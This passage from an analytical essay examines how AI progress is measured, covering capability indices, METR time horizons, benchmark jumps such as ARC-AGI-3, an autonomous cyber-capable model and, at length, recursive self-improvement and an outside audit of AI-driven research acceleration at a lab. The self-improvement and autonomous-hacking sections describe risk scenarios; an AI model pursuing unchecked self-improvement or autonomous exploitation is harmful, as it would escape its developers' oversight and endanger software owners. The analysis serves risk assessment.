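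Capability also has no natural unit. Epoch's statistical model defines ECI points as equal, much as the designers of IQ tests decide how far apart the scores lie. Stretching the top of the scale would turn a steady climb into an accelerating one. The choice of benchmarks matters too, as a rival index from the firm Artificial Analysis shows. In the first half of September 2026, the firm revised its index twice within about a week. TRT Haber's *Yapay zekada liderlik yarışı*, a Turkish news report, says that GPT-6 Astra began 5 points behind Claude Fable 5.1, was 2 points behind after the first revision and drew level at 53 after the second. Neither model had changed. Artificial Analysis (2026) puts Astra 6 points above its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on the last of these versions.

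### METR's time horizons

METR measures time horizons in human working time, a more natural unit. The horizons below are for a 50% success rate. The last column shows the doubling time since the model in the row above.

| Model | Release | 50% time horizon | Months per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 5.7 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours 34 minutes | 2.9 |
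| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 3.4 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | about a working week | 4.0 |

The first three horizons come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026). METR corrected its calculations in March, which lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%, or about a third of a doubling. The figure for Astra comes from a newer set of tasks and was reported second-hand, so the last row is only a rough guide. The calculation uses a 40-hour working week.

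In the January data, horizons doubled every 196 days since 2019 (about 3.6-fold growth a year) and every 89 days since the start of 2024 (about 17-fold). Most later estimates of the doubling time are near four months, or eightfold growth a year. Epoch AI had earlier found a much smaller change, an acceleration of 40% in October 2024. Some of the difference comes from METR's tasks. Version 1.1 of the task suite added longer tasks and dropped flawed ones, and recent progress looked faster on it than on the original.

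No model in the table jumped ahead of the trend by a year or more. Claude Opus 4.6 came six months after GPT-5, and its time horizon was 1.75 doublings longer. At one doubling every four months, the trend predicts 1.5 doublings in six months, so Claude Opus 4.6 was one month ahead of it.

METR says that estimates of a model's 50% horizon above 16 hours are unreliable with the task suite it used in early 2026. To estimate the horizon, METR needs many tasks that the model usually fails and many that it usually completes. The suite had few tasks long enough that the newest models usually failed them.

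Suppose, for example, that the suite contains eight tasks of about 16 hours, and each doubling of task length lowers the log-odds of success by 0.5. A model that completes four of the eight has a horizon of 16 hours. If it completes five, its log-odds are ln(5/3), or 0.51, and its horizon on the fitted curve is about 32 hours. If it completes six, the horizon is about 73 hours. One lucky success raises the estimate as much as four months of progress would, so the suite could neither confirm nor rule out a jump in this range.

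METR published a replacement task suite in November 2026 (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*). Its tasks are much longer, and METR had to estimate how long humans would take to complete them. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report by The Information that time horizons are still doubling every 3.6 months and that Astra can finish tasks that take a human about a working week. If that is right, the trend did not visibly break in 2026.

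In the update, models did badly on work without a checkable answer. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who has often criticised AI benchmarks, said he was not surprised. The smooth curve therefore describes tasks with clear goals. Naam makes a similar complaint in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, that horizons are far shorter for real tasks inside companies.

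METR's judgement tasks could produce the next apparent jump. If METR staff find none of the models' evaluations useful for another year and then find half of them useful, the score will go from 0% to 50%, even if the models' judgement improved gradually during that year.

### Why scores leap while skill improves steadily

Most benchmarks mark each task as passed or failed. The earlier example of a 100-step task used the formula

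$$P = r^n$$

where *r* is the chance of getting each step right and *n* is the number of steps. With 500 steps, 99% reliability gives a success rate of 0.7%, and 99.9% gives 61%. The model has gone from ten mistakes per thousand steps to one, and its score has gone from nearly nothing to a comfortable majority.

Suppose that a model's mistakes halve every four months, a perfectly smooth improvement:

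| Month | Mistakes per 1,000 steps | Success on a 500-step task |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0.7% |
| 4 | 5 | 8% |
| 8 | 2.5 | 29% |
| 12 | 1.25 | 54% |
| 16 | 0.63 | 73% |

The average number of steps before the first mistake doubles every four months, from 100 to 1,600, so a score for partial progress would show improvement from the beginning. Someone who sees only the last column would say that nothing worked at the start and that the ability appeared during the following year. A tester might even miss the initial 0.7% success rate, because there is a 95% chance that eight attempts at the task would all fail.

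The success rate depends almost entirely on the average number of mistakes in one attempt, which is *n* multiplied by the error rate. Making the task ten times longer therefore delays the rise in the success rate without making it steeper. With the error rate halving every four months, the success rate on any long task takes a little over thirteen months to rise from under 1% to about 61%, because the error rate has to fall tenfold.

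The formula assumes that mistakes are independent and never corrected. Some tasks instead contain one hard step that a model either can or can't do. On those tasks, a sudden change in the score does reflect a sudden change in ability, at least on that step.

Tests made of short questions can also leap, if the questions are all about equally hard. Epoch draws an S-shaped curve for each benchmark, which gives the score to expect at each level of the ECI:

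$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-k(\text{ECI} - d)}}$$

Here *d* is the ECI at which a model scores 50%, and *k* is the steepness of the curve. Going from 10% to 90% takes 4.4/*k* ECI points. If *k* is 0.3, that is about 15 points, or a year of progress at the recent rate. If *k* is 0.6, it takes half a year. A benchmark whose questions vary widely in difficulty has a shallower curve, so scores on it rise more slowly.

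### ARC-AGI-3

The most striking jump of 2026 was on ARC-AGI-3, the third version of Chollet's test. It puts a system into small, unfamiliar games without instructions, and the system has to work out the rules and the goal by playing. People can solve every game. The best frontier model scored 0.5% when the ARC Prize Foundation released the test in March 2026. Less than six months later, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7%.

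The table compares four models' scores with their ECI. The last column reverses the chained-step arithmetic to estimate the average number of fatal mistakes per attempt. This is −ln(score) if mistakes occur independently and an attempt succeeds only when it contains no fatal mistake.

| Model | Release | ECI | ARC-AGI-3 score | Implied fatal mistakes per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 155.0 | 0.5% | 5.3 |
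| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | 161.6 | 30.2% | 1.2 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 167 | 62.7% | 0.47 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 173.4 | 79% | 0.24 |

The steps on the ECI are nearly equal, at about 5 to 7 points each. On ARC-AGI-3, the first two steps correspond to gains of 30 and 33 percentage points, and the third to only 16. Much of the leap is therefore what we would expect if general capability had risen at an ordinary pace and scores on the test rise steeply with capability. Scores on other tests rose far less. OpenAI reports that Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests how well a model operates a computer, compared with 65.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

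But chained steps do not explain all of the rise in ARC-AGI-3 scores. The implied number of mistakes per attempt fell elevenfold between Opus 4.6 and Astra, while METR's time horizons grew only about 3.3-fold, from 12 hours to a working week. If mistakes had also fallen 3.3-fold, Astra would have averaged 1.6 per attempt and scored about 20%. Models improved faster on these games than on METR's tasks, perhaps because developers trained them on similar games or because the models became better at exploring. The comparison is loose, because ARC-AGI-3 scores also depend on how efficiently a system plays compared with people and so are not simple pass rates.

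Astra has a second ARC-AGI-3 score, 99.9%, from the same day. The two scores come from different "harnesses", the software that passes the game to the model, returns its moves and controls how much of the earlier play remains available to the model. The 62.7% comes from ARC Prize's Standard harness, which is the same for every developer's models. The 99.9% comes from a Provider Adapter harness, which uses features that OpenAI designed for managing long contexts. ARC Prize treats the standard figure as the one to compare across models. Zvi gives Astra's score on the second harness as 98.6%, slightly lower than the figure ARC Prize announced.

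A plot that runs from 0.5% in March to 99.9% in September therefore combines two test setups. Fable 5.2 shows a similar but smaller gap, with 79% on the standard harness and 97.7% on its provider's. The results from the second harness are still relevant to whether capability rose abruptly. Astra's remaining failures on the standard test seem to have come mostly from losing track of what had already happened, and better software removed nearly all of them without changing the model's weights. This is a small overhang of the kind discussed earlier. A user who switched harnesses would have seen the failure rate drop from 37% to almost nothing in an afternoon.

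### Emergent abilities

Researchers argued about such leaps long before ARC-AGI-3. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei et al., 2022) called an ability emergent if small models lack it and larger ones have it, so that it couldn't be predicted by extrapolating from the small ones. For example, GPT-3's scores on two- and three-digit arithmetic were close to zero for versions with fewer than about 13 billion weights, then rose sharply at that size. If many abilities behaved like this, developers could not know what their next model would be able to do until they had trained it.

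*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) attributes models' apparent sudden gains in ability to how tests are scored. Suppose a test counts a four-digit answer only if all four digits are right. As a model's accuracy per digit rises from 30% to 60% to 90%, its score goes from 0.8% to 13% to 66%. When the researchers counted wrong digits instead, the same models improved smoothly. They found that over 92% of the apparent emergent abilities in one large collection of tests occurred under two scoring rules, one that required an exact match and one that gave credit only when the model's top choice on a multiple-choice question was correct. They also made ordinary image-recognition networks appear to gain abilities suddenly by scoring them harshly.

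All-or-nothing scoring explained many of the leaps, but such scores are often the ones that matter in practice. Someone who needs the right answer to a sum gets no benefit from three correct digits out of four, so what people can do with a model may change as abruptly as its score. Some leaps also remain under finer scores. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du et al., 2024) found tasks on which models performed at chance until their pretraining loss fell below a certain level and then improved, even when performance was measured with a continuous score.

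Researchers have since focused on whether they can predict such changes. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, Snell and colleagues (2024) gave small models extra training on a task, which made the ability appear earlier. They used the results to estimate when ordinary models would acquire it. In some cases this worked for models trained with up to four times as much computation. If computation grows fivefold a year, that gives about ten months' warning.

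Later results have been less encouraging. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) reanalysed published experiments and found that performance on particular tasks followed a predictable trend only 39% of the time. Small changes to an experiment could alter the trend completely. For *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025), Zhao and colleagues trained the same small networks repeatedly from different random starting points. On some tasks the networks fell into two groups, one that learned the skill and one that didn't. The chance of success rose smoothly with network size, but anyone who trained only one network of each size could see a sudden jump. Frontier developers train one very expensive model at a time, so they may be in that position.

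Epoch's 2026 comparison of curves comes closest to testing capability forecasts at the frontier, and it suggests that averages over many tasks are easier to predict than single tasks. But its best forecast used two lines, and nobody could have drawn the second before reasoning models existed. Forecasts of this kind work well between changes of method but don't predict when those changes will come.

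### Claude Mythos Preview

The strongest candidate for a recent jump in capability is Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic announced in April 2026 that the model could find software vulnerabilities on its own, and that partners in the Project Glasswing programme were already using it to find and fix bugs.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, tracks how well they carry out cyber tasks without human help. In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026), it reported that Mythos Preview was well above the earlier trend and calculated that METR's 80% time horizon was doubling every 4.2 months. Marcus replied to the excitement over Mythos by pointing out that it was close to trend on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI).

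Epoch's public table supports Marcus, though only indirectly, because it has no score for Mythos Preview. It gives a score of 162.5 to Claude Fable 5, the related model that Anthropic released in June. That is half a point above Epoch's trend line, or about two weeks ahead of it. Even if Mythos Preview had scored the same in April, it would have been about 3 points above the line, or two and a half months ahead.

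METR's measurements do not contradict him either. METR gave Mythos Preview a horizon of at least 16 hours, and Globaia puts the central figure at roughly 17. Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of 12 hours two months earlier, so the increase is about half a doubling, which fits a four-month doubling time. But this estimate is in the range that METR calls unreliable, so the true figure could have been much higher.

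The Institute and Marcus can both be right, because the ECI contains little about cyber skills. Epoch calculates a separate Cyber ECI from many benchmarks that it leaves out of the general index. A jump confined to cyber skills would hardly show in the general index. Suppose a model gains 42 points in one domain, which would normally take three years, and that domain has a twentieth of the weight in the general index. The index would rise by about 2 points, which is under two months of ordinary progress.

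Finding and exploiting a vulnerability also takes a long chain of steps, so the arithmetic of the 500-step task applies. A model that made half as many mistakes as its predecessor could go from breaking into almost none of its targets to breaking into a fair share of them. The Institute's results could then reflect steady gains in reliability that crossed the threshold for this kind of work, though the risk to software owners would be the same.

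Some evidence suggests that the change was real outside the laboratory. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that 21 large organisations disclosed about 1,500 serious vulnerabilities in June 2026, more than 3.5 times the highest monthly total before Mythos. The number depends on how hard people look as well as on what the model can do, and Anthropic's partners had spent weeks looking. Still, a surge of that size is what one would expect from a model that made a slow and expensive search cheap.

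On this evidence, Mythos Preview was probably a substantial jump in cyber capability and at most a small one in general capability. It is harder to say whether it also marked a lasting change of pace. Zvi rejects the view that Mythos was a single step in an otherwise unchanged rate, because Anthropic's unreleased models do not fit it, though he thinks the public models alone could support it. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's finding, based partly on the unreleased models, that Anthropic's pace has roughly doubled. Outsiders can't check that finding against the public ECI, because Anthropic's internal version relies mostly on the company's private benchmarks.

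## AI research done by AI as a source of sudden speed

If AI helps improve AI, each generation of models can shorten the wait for the next. Researchers call this recursive self-improvement. It could make powerful AI seem to arrive suddenly, even without a large discovery. METR found that Anthropic's pace has roughly doubled, which suggests that the process may have begun.

### Why a smooth loop can look like a jump

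Suppose AI capability takes 12 months to double the first time, and each later doubling takes 70% as long as the one before because better AI does more of the research. The intervals are 12 months, 8.4, 5.9, 4.1 and so on. They shrink so quickly that even an endless series of them adds up to a finite time:

$$12 + 12(0.7) + 12(0.7)^2 + \dots = \frac{12}{1 - 0.7} = 40 \text{ months}$$

Capability can't become infinite after 40 months, so something outside the formula, such as the supply of chips, has to slow it down first. But ten doublings, a thousandfold improvement, fit into the first 39 months.

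If the remaining problems get harder faster than AI gets better at solving them, each doubling takes longer than the last. The table shows how many months it takes to reach a given capability in three cases:

| Doublings | Capability | Each takes 70% as long | Each takes 12 months | Each takes 30% longer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 3 | 8 | 26 | 36 | 48 |
| 5 | 32 | 33 | 60 | 109 |
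| 10 | 1,024 | 39 | 120 | 511 |

The fastest and slowest cases are less than two years apart at the third doubling but almost forty years apart at the tenth, so it is hard to tell from early data which case we are in.

Even in the fastest case, capability never jumps. If each doubling is predicted to take as long as the last, the second comes 3.6 months early and later ones are early by less. AI Impacts accepts that such a loop would not strictly be a discontinuity, because each step is only a little faster than the last, but says it could seem much like one to us. Someone who checked once a year would see capability double in the first year, triple in the second and grow fifteenfold in the third. Someone who kept extrapolating from the first year would not find AI ten years ahead of the forecast until the fourteenth doubling, about eight days before the end of the 40 months.

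### What decides whether doublings get shorter

Epoch AI and Davidson, who works at the research group Forethought, both use a number called *r* for the returns to research. It is how many times capability doubles when the total research effort so far doubles. Capability here usually means software efficiency, which is how much useful AI work a developer can get from a fixed set of chips.

Suppose that AI does all the research and that *r* is 2. Doubling capability then takes √2, or 1.41, times the total effort so far, so each doubling needs 1.41 times as much new effort as the previous one. But each doubling also doubles the amount of research labour. The next doubling therefore takes 1.41/2, or 71%, as long, which is almost exactly the fastest case in the table. In general,

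$$\frac{\text{next interval}}{\text{last interval}} = \frac{2^{1/r}}{2} = 2^{1/r - 1}$$

When *r* is 1, the intervals stay the same and progress is a steady exponential. The intervals shrink when *r* is above 1 and grow when it is below 1. An *r* of about 0.73 gives the slowest case in the table. Small differences have large effects when *r* is near 1. At an *r* of 1.2, each interval is 89% as long as the last, and the infinite series adds up to 110 months instead of about 40.

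Existing estimates of *r* don't settle whether it is above 1. Epoch AI's estimates, based on the history of software for tasks such as chess and image recognition, fall on both sides of 1, with wide margins of error. Davidson's central guess is a little above 1. Nobody can measure *r* directly for a frontier developer where AI does all the research, because no such developer exists. *r* must also fall eventually, as software approaches the best that the hardware allows, so a loop that starts fast can still die out.

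In July 2026, Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham introduced a paper for METR that models whether the feedback from AI doing AI research could be strong enough to make the acceleration self-sustaining. AI could speed up research without meeting that condition. For example, it could double the pace of research only once, or progress could keep accelerating only because the company keeps buying chips.

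### The parts of research that stay slow

Until AI does all the research, Amdahl's law limits how much it can speed up the whole. The law comes from computer engineering. If a share *p* of the work goes *s* times faster and the rest doesn't change, then

$$\text{overall speed-up} = \frac{1}{(1 - p) + p/s}$$

Suppose a research project takes 100 days, and AI does 80 days' worth of the work ten times faster. That part now takes 8 days and the rest still takes 20, so the project finishes in 28 days, about 3.6 times faster. Even if AI did its part instantly, the project would still take 20 days, so the speed-up can't exceed fivefold.

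But a 3.6-fold speed-up would be dramatic, and it doesn't require AI that can do the whole job. METR (2026) objected in its review of Anthropic's February risk report that the company had overlooked this possibility, that research could accelerate substantially before it is fully automated. METR still agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research was very low.

Amdahl's law also assumes that people keep doing the different parts of the work in fixed proportions, but Anthropic's programmers apparently haven't. In the second quarter of 2026 they merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Thomas Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving his own view, points out that an eightfold increase is impossible if coding used to take half of a researcher's time and every piece of research needs a fixed amount of code. Even instant coding would then only double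 the amount of research, and therefore the amount of code. Researchers must be doing more of the kind of work that uses code, or writing code that adds little.

Kwa calculates that eight times as much code makes a researcher √8, or 2.8, times as productive if code and other work count equally and can partly replace each other. But when code takes little effort to produce, people write a lot that is barely useful, such as web pages for displaying an experiment they would otherwise have followed in a terminal. AI also tends to write more lines for the same function. After roughly correcting for this, Kwa gets between 1.8 and 2.1. His central estimate is about 2.5, and he notes that some of his METR colleagues disagree.

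### Whether researchers can replace chips

Faster researchers still have to wait for experiments. Developers test a new training method mostly by training models with it, which takes chips. If AI multiplies the number of researchers by ten and the number of chips stays the same, each researcher can run only a tenth as many experiments. They can make up for some of this by choosing experiments better, running smaller ones and stopping failing ones early.

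Kwa uses a rough formula from Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research:

$$\text{research speed} = L^{0.55} \times C^{0.45}$$

Here *L* is research labour and *C* is computing power, each as a multiple of its starting level. If AI makes researchers 2.8 times as productive and computing power doesn't change, research goes 1.8 times as fast. To double the pace of research, AI has to make researchers 3.5 times as productive.

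The formula assumes that labour can always replace some computing power. Amdahl's law is the pessimistic alternative, here with 45% of the time spent waiting for experiments that nothing can shorten:

| Research labour multiplied by | Speed-up by Greenblatt's formula | Speed-up by Amdahl's law |
|---|---|---|
| 2.8 | 1.8 | 1.6 |
| 10 | 3.5 | 2.0 |
| 100 | 13 | 2.2 |

The two assumptions give nearly the same answer at the level of productivity that Kwa estimates for 2026. Their answers diverge only when AI does many times more research than people, so experience so far gives little evidence about which assumption is right.

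A compute bottleneck can also weaken the feedback loop without stopping it. With a fixed set of chips and Greenblatt's exponent, doubling AI's capability makes research only 2<sup>0.55</sup>, or 1.46, times faster. Each doubling is then shorter than the last only if *r* is above about 1.8, rather than 1. At an *r* of 2, the endless series of doublings would take 29 years instead of 41 months.

Attempts to measure how far labour can replace computing power have given contradictory results. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Whitfill and Cheryl Wu fitted two economic models to a decade of data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese developer DeepSeek. In one model, labour could replace computing power quite easily. The other accounted for the need to scale up experiments as frontier models grow, and in it the two were complements, so more of one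 was of little use without more of the other. It is hard to tell from the data which model is right, because developers were hiring researchers and buying chips at the same time.

OpenAI quickly reused freed chips in August 2026, which shows that chips were scarce, but more or better researchers might still have helped without more chips.

In practice, developers keep adding chips. Kwa says that computing power is tripling each year, which by Greenblatt's formula makes research about 1.6 times faster each year even if AI contributes nothing. If computing power grew eightfold in two years while researchers became 3.5 times as productive, research would go about five times faster, though harder problems would offset some of that gain.

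### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The best outside evidence on whether the loop has started is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff worked at Anthropic for 11 weeks, from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about 15 employees and saw internal data on training, computing power, headcount and the scores of unreleased models. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff and that METR accepted no payment.

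METR's main measure was AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. In the passages that Zvi quotes, METR estimates that the scores of Anthropic's models have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Overall, METR judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but that a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising.

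The result depends on the method more than the confidence interval indicates. According to Bot Mutiny, other reasonable analyses gave values from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the acceleration was only 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals'.

The measured acceleration also depends on the date at which the analyst splits the data. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* reports that when Anthropic released Mythos Preview in April, it found that growth had risen from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year (1.86-fold) if the new trend began with Claude Opus 4.5. If the trend began one model later, with Opus 4.6, growth had risen from 15.7 to 67.4 points a year (4.28-fold). The second figure depends heavily on the one jump to Mythos Preview. According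 to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR had several more models to work with by October, including three that Anthropic had finished training since July.

Training compute was still growing and presumably accounts for some of Anthropic's progress, but METR was confident that faster growth in compute had not caused the acceleration. Staff told METR that AI was speeding up research mainly as an assistant, though METR saw signs that fully autonomous work would soon matter more.

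In informal polls, employees who used the most capable internal model said that it made them 12 times as productive on average. Infobae reports that METR treated these answers as very weak evidence. METR had good reason to, because Kwa recalls an earlier METR trial in which programmers thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower. But even if the figure of 12 were accurate, it would be compatible with METR's result. If AI made half of all research work 12 times faster and left the rest unchanged, research overall would be only about 1.8 times faster, by Amdahl's law.

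METR saw no significant bottleneck in algorithms, training compute, compute for experiments or data that would stop further progress in the next 12 months. However, its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it got more detailed information, and it said it wasn't confident in its conclusion.

Outsiders can't check much of this. METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of what METR had found to be the most informative evidence. According to ETV Bharat, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public that month, and investors may like evidence of rapid progress.

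One reason to take METR's judgement seriously is that its staff had thought a marked acceleration would be surprising. *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, uncutnews.ch's German reprint of the report, includes their reasoning that research has diminishing returns and depends on computing power, so such an acceleration would take remarkable growth in other inputs. According to Zvi, Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up research only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026.

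### How much of the acceleration came from AI

METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration in October 2026, while other causes had probably played a large part in late 2025. If the index is growing 1.9 times as fast as before, the increase is 0.9 times the old rate, and 80% of that is about 0.7. AI alone would then have made Anthropic's progress about 1.7 times as fast. By Greenblatt's formula, researchers would have to be about 2.6 times as productive to produce that speedup, which is close to Kwa's estimate in July and far below the 12 times in the staff polls.

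A factor of 1.7 is also consistent with most of Anthropic's statements. In April, the company said acceleration was "well short of a sustained, AI-attributable doubling" of its overall pace. In its August risk report, it said AI was making research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. In September, when it released Claude Opus 5.5, it put the speed-up at 1.5 times or more.

METR nevertheless thought the August report gave readers the wrong impression. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) says the central estimate in the private version was just below two, and that Anthropic thought the true figure could plausibly be higher. One of the company's indicators implied 1.97. METR suggested "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR's conclusion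 that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration".

The difference between 1.7 and 2 barely affects how soon Anthropic will build more capable models, but it matters for the company's safety rules, which treat a doubling of its pace as a warning sign. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low, but thought those models had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

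The economists Imas and Garicano instead attribute much of the acceleration to faster growth in spending and other inputs, although Naam notes that their analysis does not show how much of the gain came from AI. He also thinks much of Anthropic's public acceleration came from catching up with rivals. METR's findings fit this explanation: it found a smaller acceleration across all developers and warned that Anthropic's growth before late 2025 may have been unusually slow.

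The two explanations are compatible even though METR ruled out training compute as the cause, because developers spend money on more than training. Anthropic also pays for staff, for experiments and for the chips that run its research agents. If it doubles its spending on those agents and research speeds up, an economist would be right to attribute the gain to spending, and METR would be right to attribute it to AI.

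The distinction matters more for predicting whether the acceleration will last. Better models bring in more revenue, which pays for more chips and then for better models. Benjamin Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that the combined revenue of frontier companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an eightfold annual rate in 2026. Revenue can't grow eightfold every year for long, so this loop would eventually slow, while a self-sustaining software loop could continue.

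Other developers give AI less credit than METR does. OpenAI attributes its steep pretraining gains of 2026 mainly to long-term investment, and Google reported no significant end-to-end acceleration of its research. Models' short time horizons on real research tasks also suggest that people still do much of the work that limits the pace of progress.

### Whether the loop will stay small

AI Impacts made a more general objection to predictions of an intelligence explosion years before these data existed. It argued that positive feedback loops are common but very rarely move fast enough and far enough to dominate. For decades, for example, engineers have used computers to design better computers, and chips improved at a fairly steady exponential rate throughout. The fact that AI can help to improve AI is therefore not enough to show that an intelligence explosion will follow.

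AI Impacts also said it would change its mind if it had a strong reason to expect an unusually fast and persistent loop, or if quantitative models based on current relationships between the variables implied very fast growth in intelligence. METR's assessment provides some of the second kind of evidence. If AI has really made a frontier developer's progress 1.7 times faster, the loop is already too large to ignore.

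The data up to October 2026 fit both a lasting but constant speedup and one that keeps growing, because a single change of slope could be the result of adopting a very good tool once or the beginning of an explosion. If Anthropic's pace stays at 1.9 times the old rate, the next three years will bring as much progress as 5.7 years at the old rate. If the pace instead rises another 1.9-fold every year, they will bring more than 23 years' worth.

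METR gives some reasons why the faster case may be closer to the truth, including signs that some growth rates have recently risen again. It also warns that AECI consists largely of tasks with checkable answers and may overstate how much models have improved overall. Davidson judges the report to be only moderate evidence of continued acceleration, which seems about right.

Doubling times that kept getting shorter after a developer's spending on chips and staff had levelled off would be better evidence of a self-sustaining loop. Spending hasn't levelled off at any of the leading companies, so nobody can yet tell how much of the acceleration would continue without the extra money.

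## How forecasts of AI progress have fared

Since 2024, most forecasters have expected AI to improve more slowly than it has. *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compared 18 months of forecasts with their outcomes. The general public underestimated progress the most, along with superforecasters, who have unusually good records on geopolitical questions. AI experts came closer but still underestimated it, while company leaders slightly overestimated it.

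Many of these forecasts come from a panel run by the Forecasting Research Institute. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes its monthly surveys of computer scientists, economists, technologists and the public. Todd, a panel member, argued in March 2025 that AGI might well arrive by 2030, so he has an interest in finding that doubters were wrong, but he also counts several of his own forecasts as wrong.

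Two other sources are AI Impacts' December 2024 survey of researchers and *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a detailed scenario in which AI becomes superintelligent within about three years. The table compares some of the forecasts with what happened. FrontierMath is Epoch AI's set of very hard mathematics problems with checkable answers. LiveCodeBench Pro is a set of programming-contest problems, and SWE-bench Verified tests whether models can fix faults in real software.

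| Question | Forecaster | Forecast | Target date | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI solves a mathematics problem of Millennium Prize standing | Median researcher | Even chance | About 2054 | Claimed in September 2026 |
| FrontierMath score | Todd | 32% | End of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro score | Todd | 23% | End of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| 80% time horizon | Most of the panel | 3 hours | End of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
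| OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined annualised revenue | Superforecasters | $90 billion | End of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Largest AI company's annualised revenue | *AI 2027* | $38 billion | September 2026 | About $65 billion |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most of the panel | 4% | End of 2025 | 5.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified score | *AI 2027* | 85% | Mid-2025 | 74.5% |
| OpenAI's valuation | *AI 2027* | $500 billion | June 2025 | Reached by October 2025 |
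| Share of code written by AI | Dario Amodei, Anthropic | 90% | 2025 | Not reached |
| Effect on jobs and economic output | Most forecasters | Small | Late 2026 | Small so far |

Todd's FrontierMath and LiveCodeBench Pro forecasts were more optimistic than most, so the typical panel member underestimated progress by even more. But respondents to a separate survey overestimated progress on SWE-bench Verified. They expected a score of 88% by the end of 2025, and the best model reached 81%.

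### Researchers, the public and company leaders

AI Impacts invited 19,874 people who had published at leading AI venues and analysed 1,580 responses, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report. About one in ten replied. Staff of frontier developers are probably under-represented, because their companies now publish less at those venues. The respondents were less likely than company leaders to have seen unreleased models.

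AI Impacts has asked researchers four times when there will be an even chance of "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people:

| Survey | Median answer | Years away |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 45 |
| 2022 | 2059 | 37 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 24 |
| 2024 | 2042 | 18 |

Nobody can tell yet whether these dates are right, but the revisions are informative. A forecaster who makes full use of the evidence should move a date later about as often as earlier. Three revisions in the same direction would happen by chance one time in four, so the direction alone is weak evidence. The 17-year shift between 2022 and 2024 is harder to attribute to chance.

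The answers also depend heavily on wording. When AI Impacts asked instead when machines would be able to do every occupation, the median answer in 2024 was 2098. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) gives the previous answers to this question as 2164 and then 2116. Machines that can do every task can presumably do every occupation, so the 56-year gap between the answers for tasks and occupations makes little sense, and AI Impacts can't fully explain it. Any single date from the survey, including 2054 for mathematics, deserves some caution.

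Members of the public expected less progress than experts in 71% of the panel's forecasts. For example, experts thought generative AI would assist with 18% of American working hours by 2030, and the public's median forecast was 10%.

When company leaders say something will happen in six months, Todd suggests expecting it in six to eighteen. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) is harsher, marking as correct only one of the five well-known predictions it had settled by September. That prediction was that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The four misses include Elon Musk's claim that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025 and Sam Altman's that AI agents would join the workforce that year. But the site selects the most prominent predictions, and five is too few to estimate anyone's accuracy.

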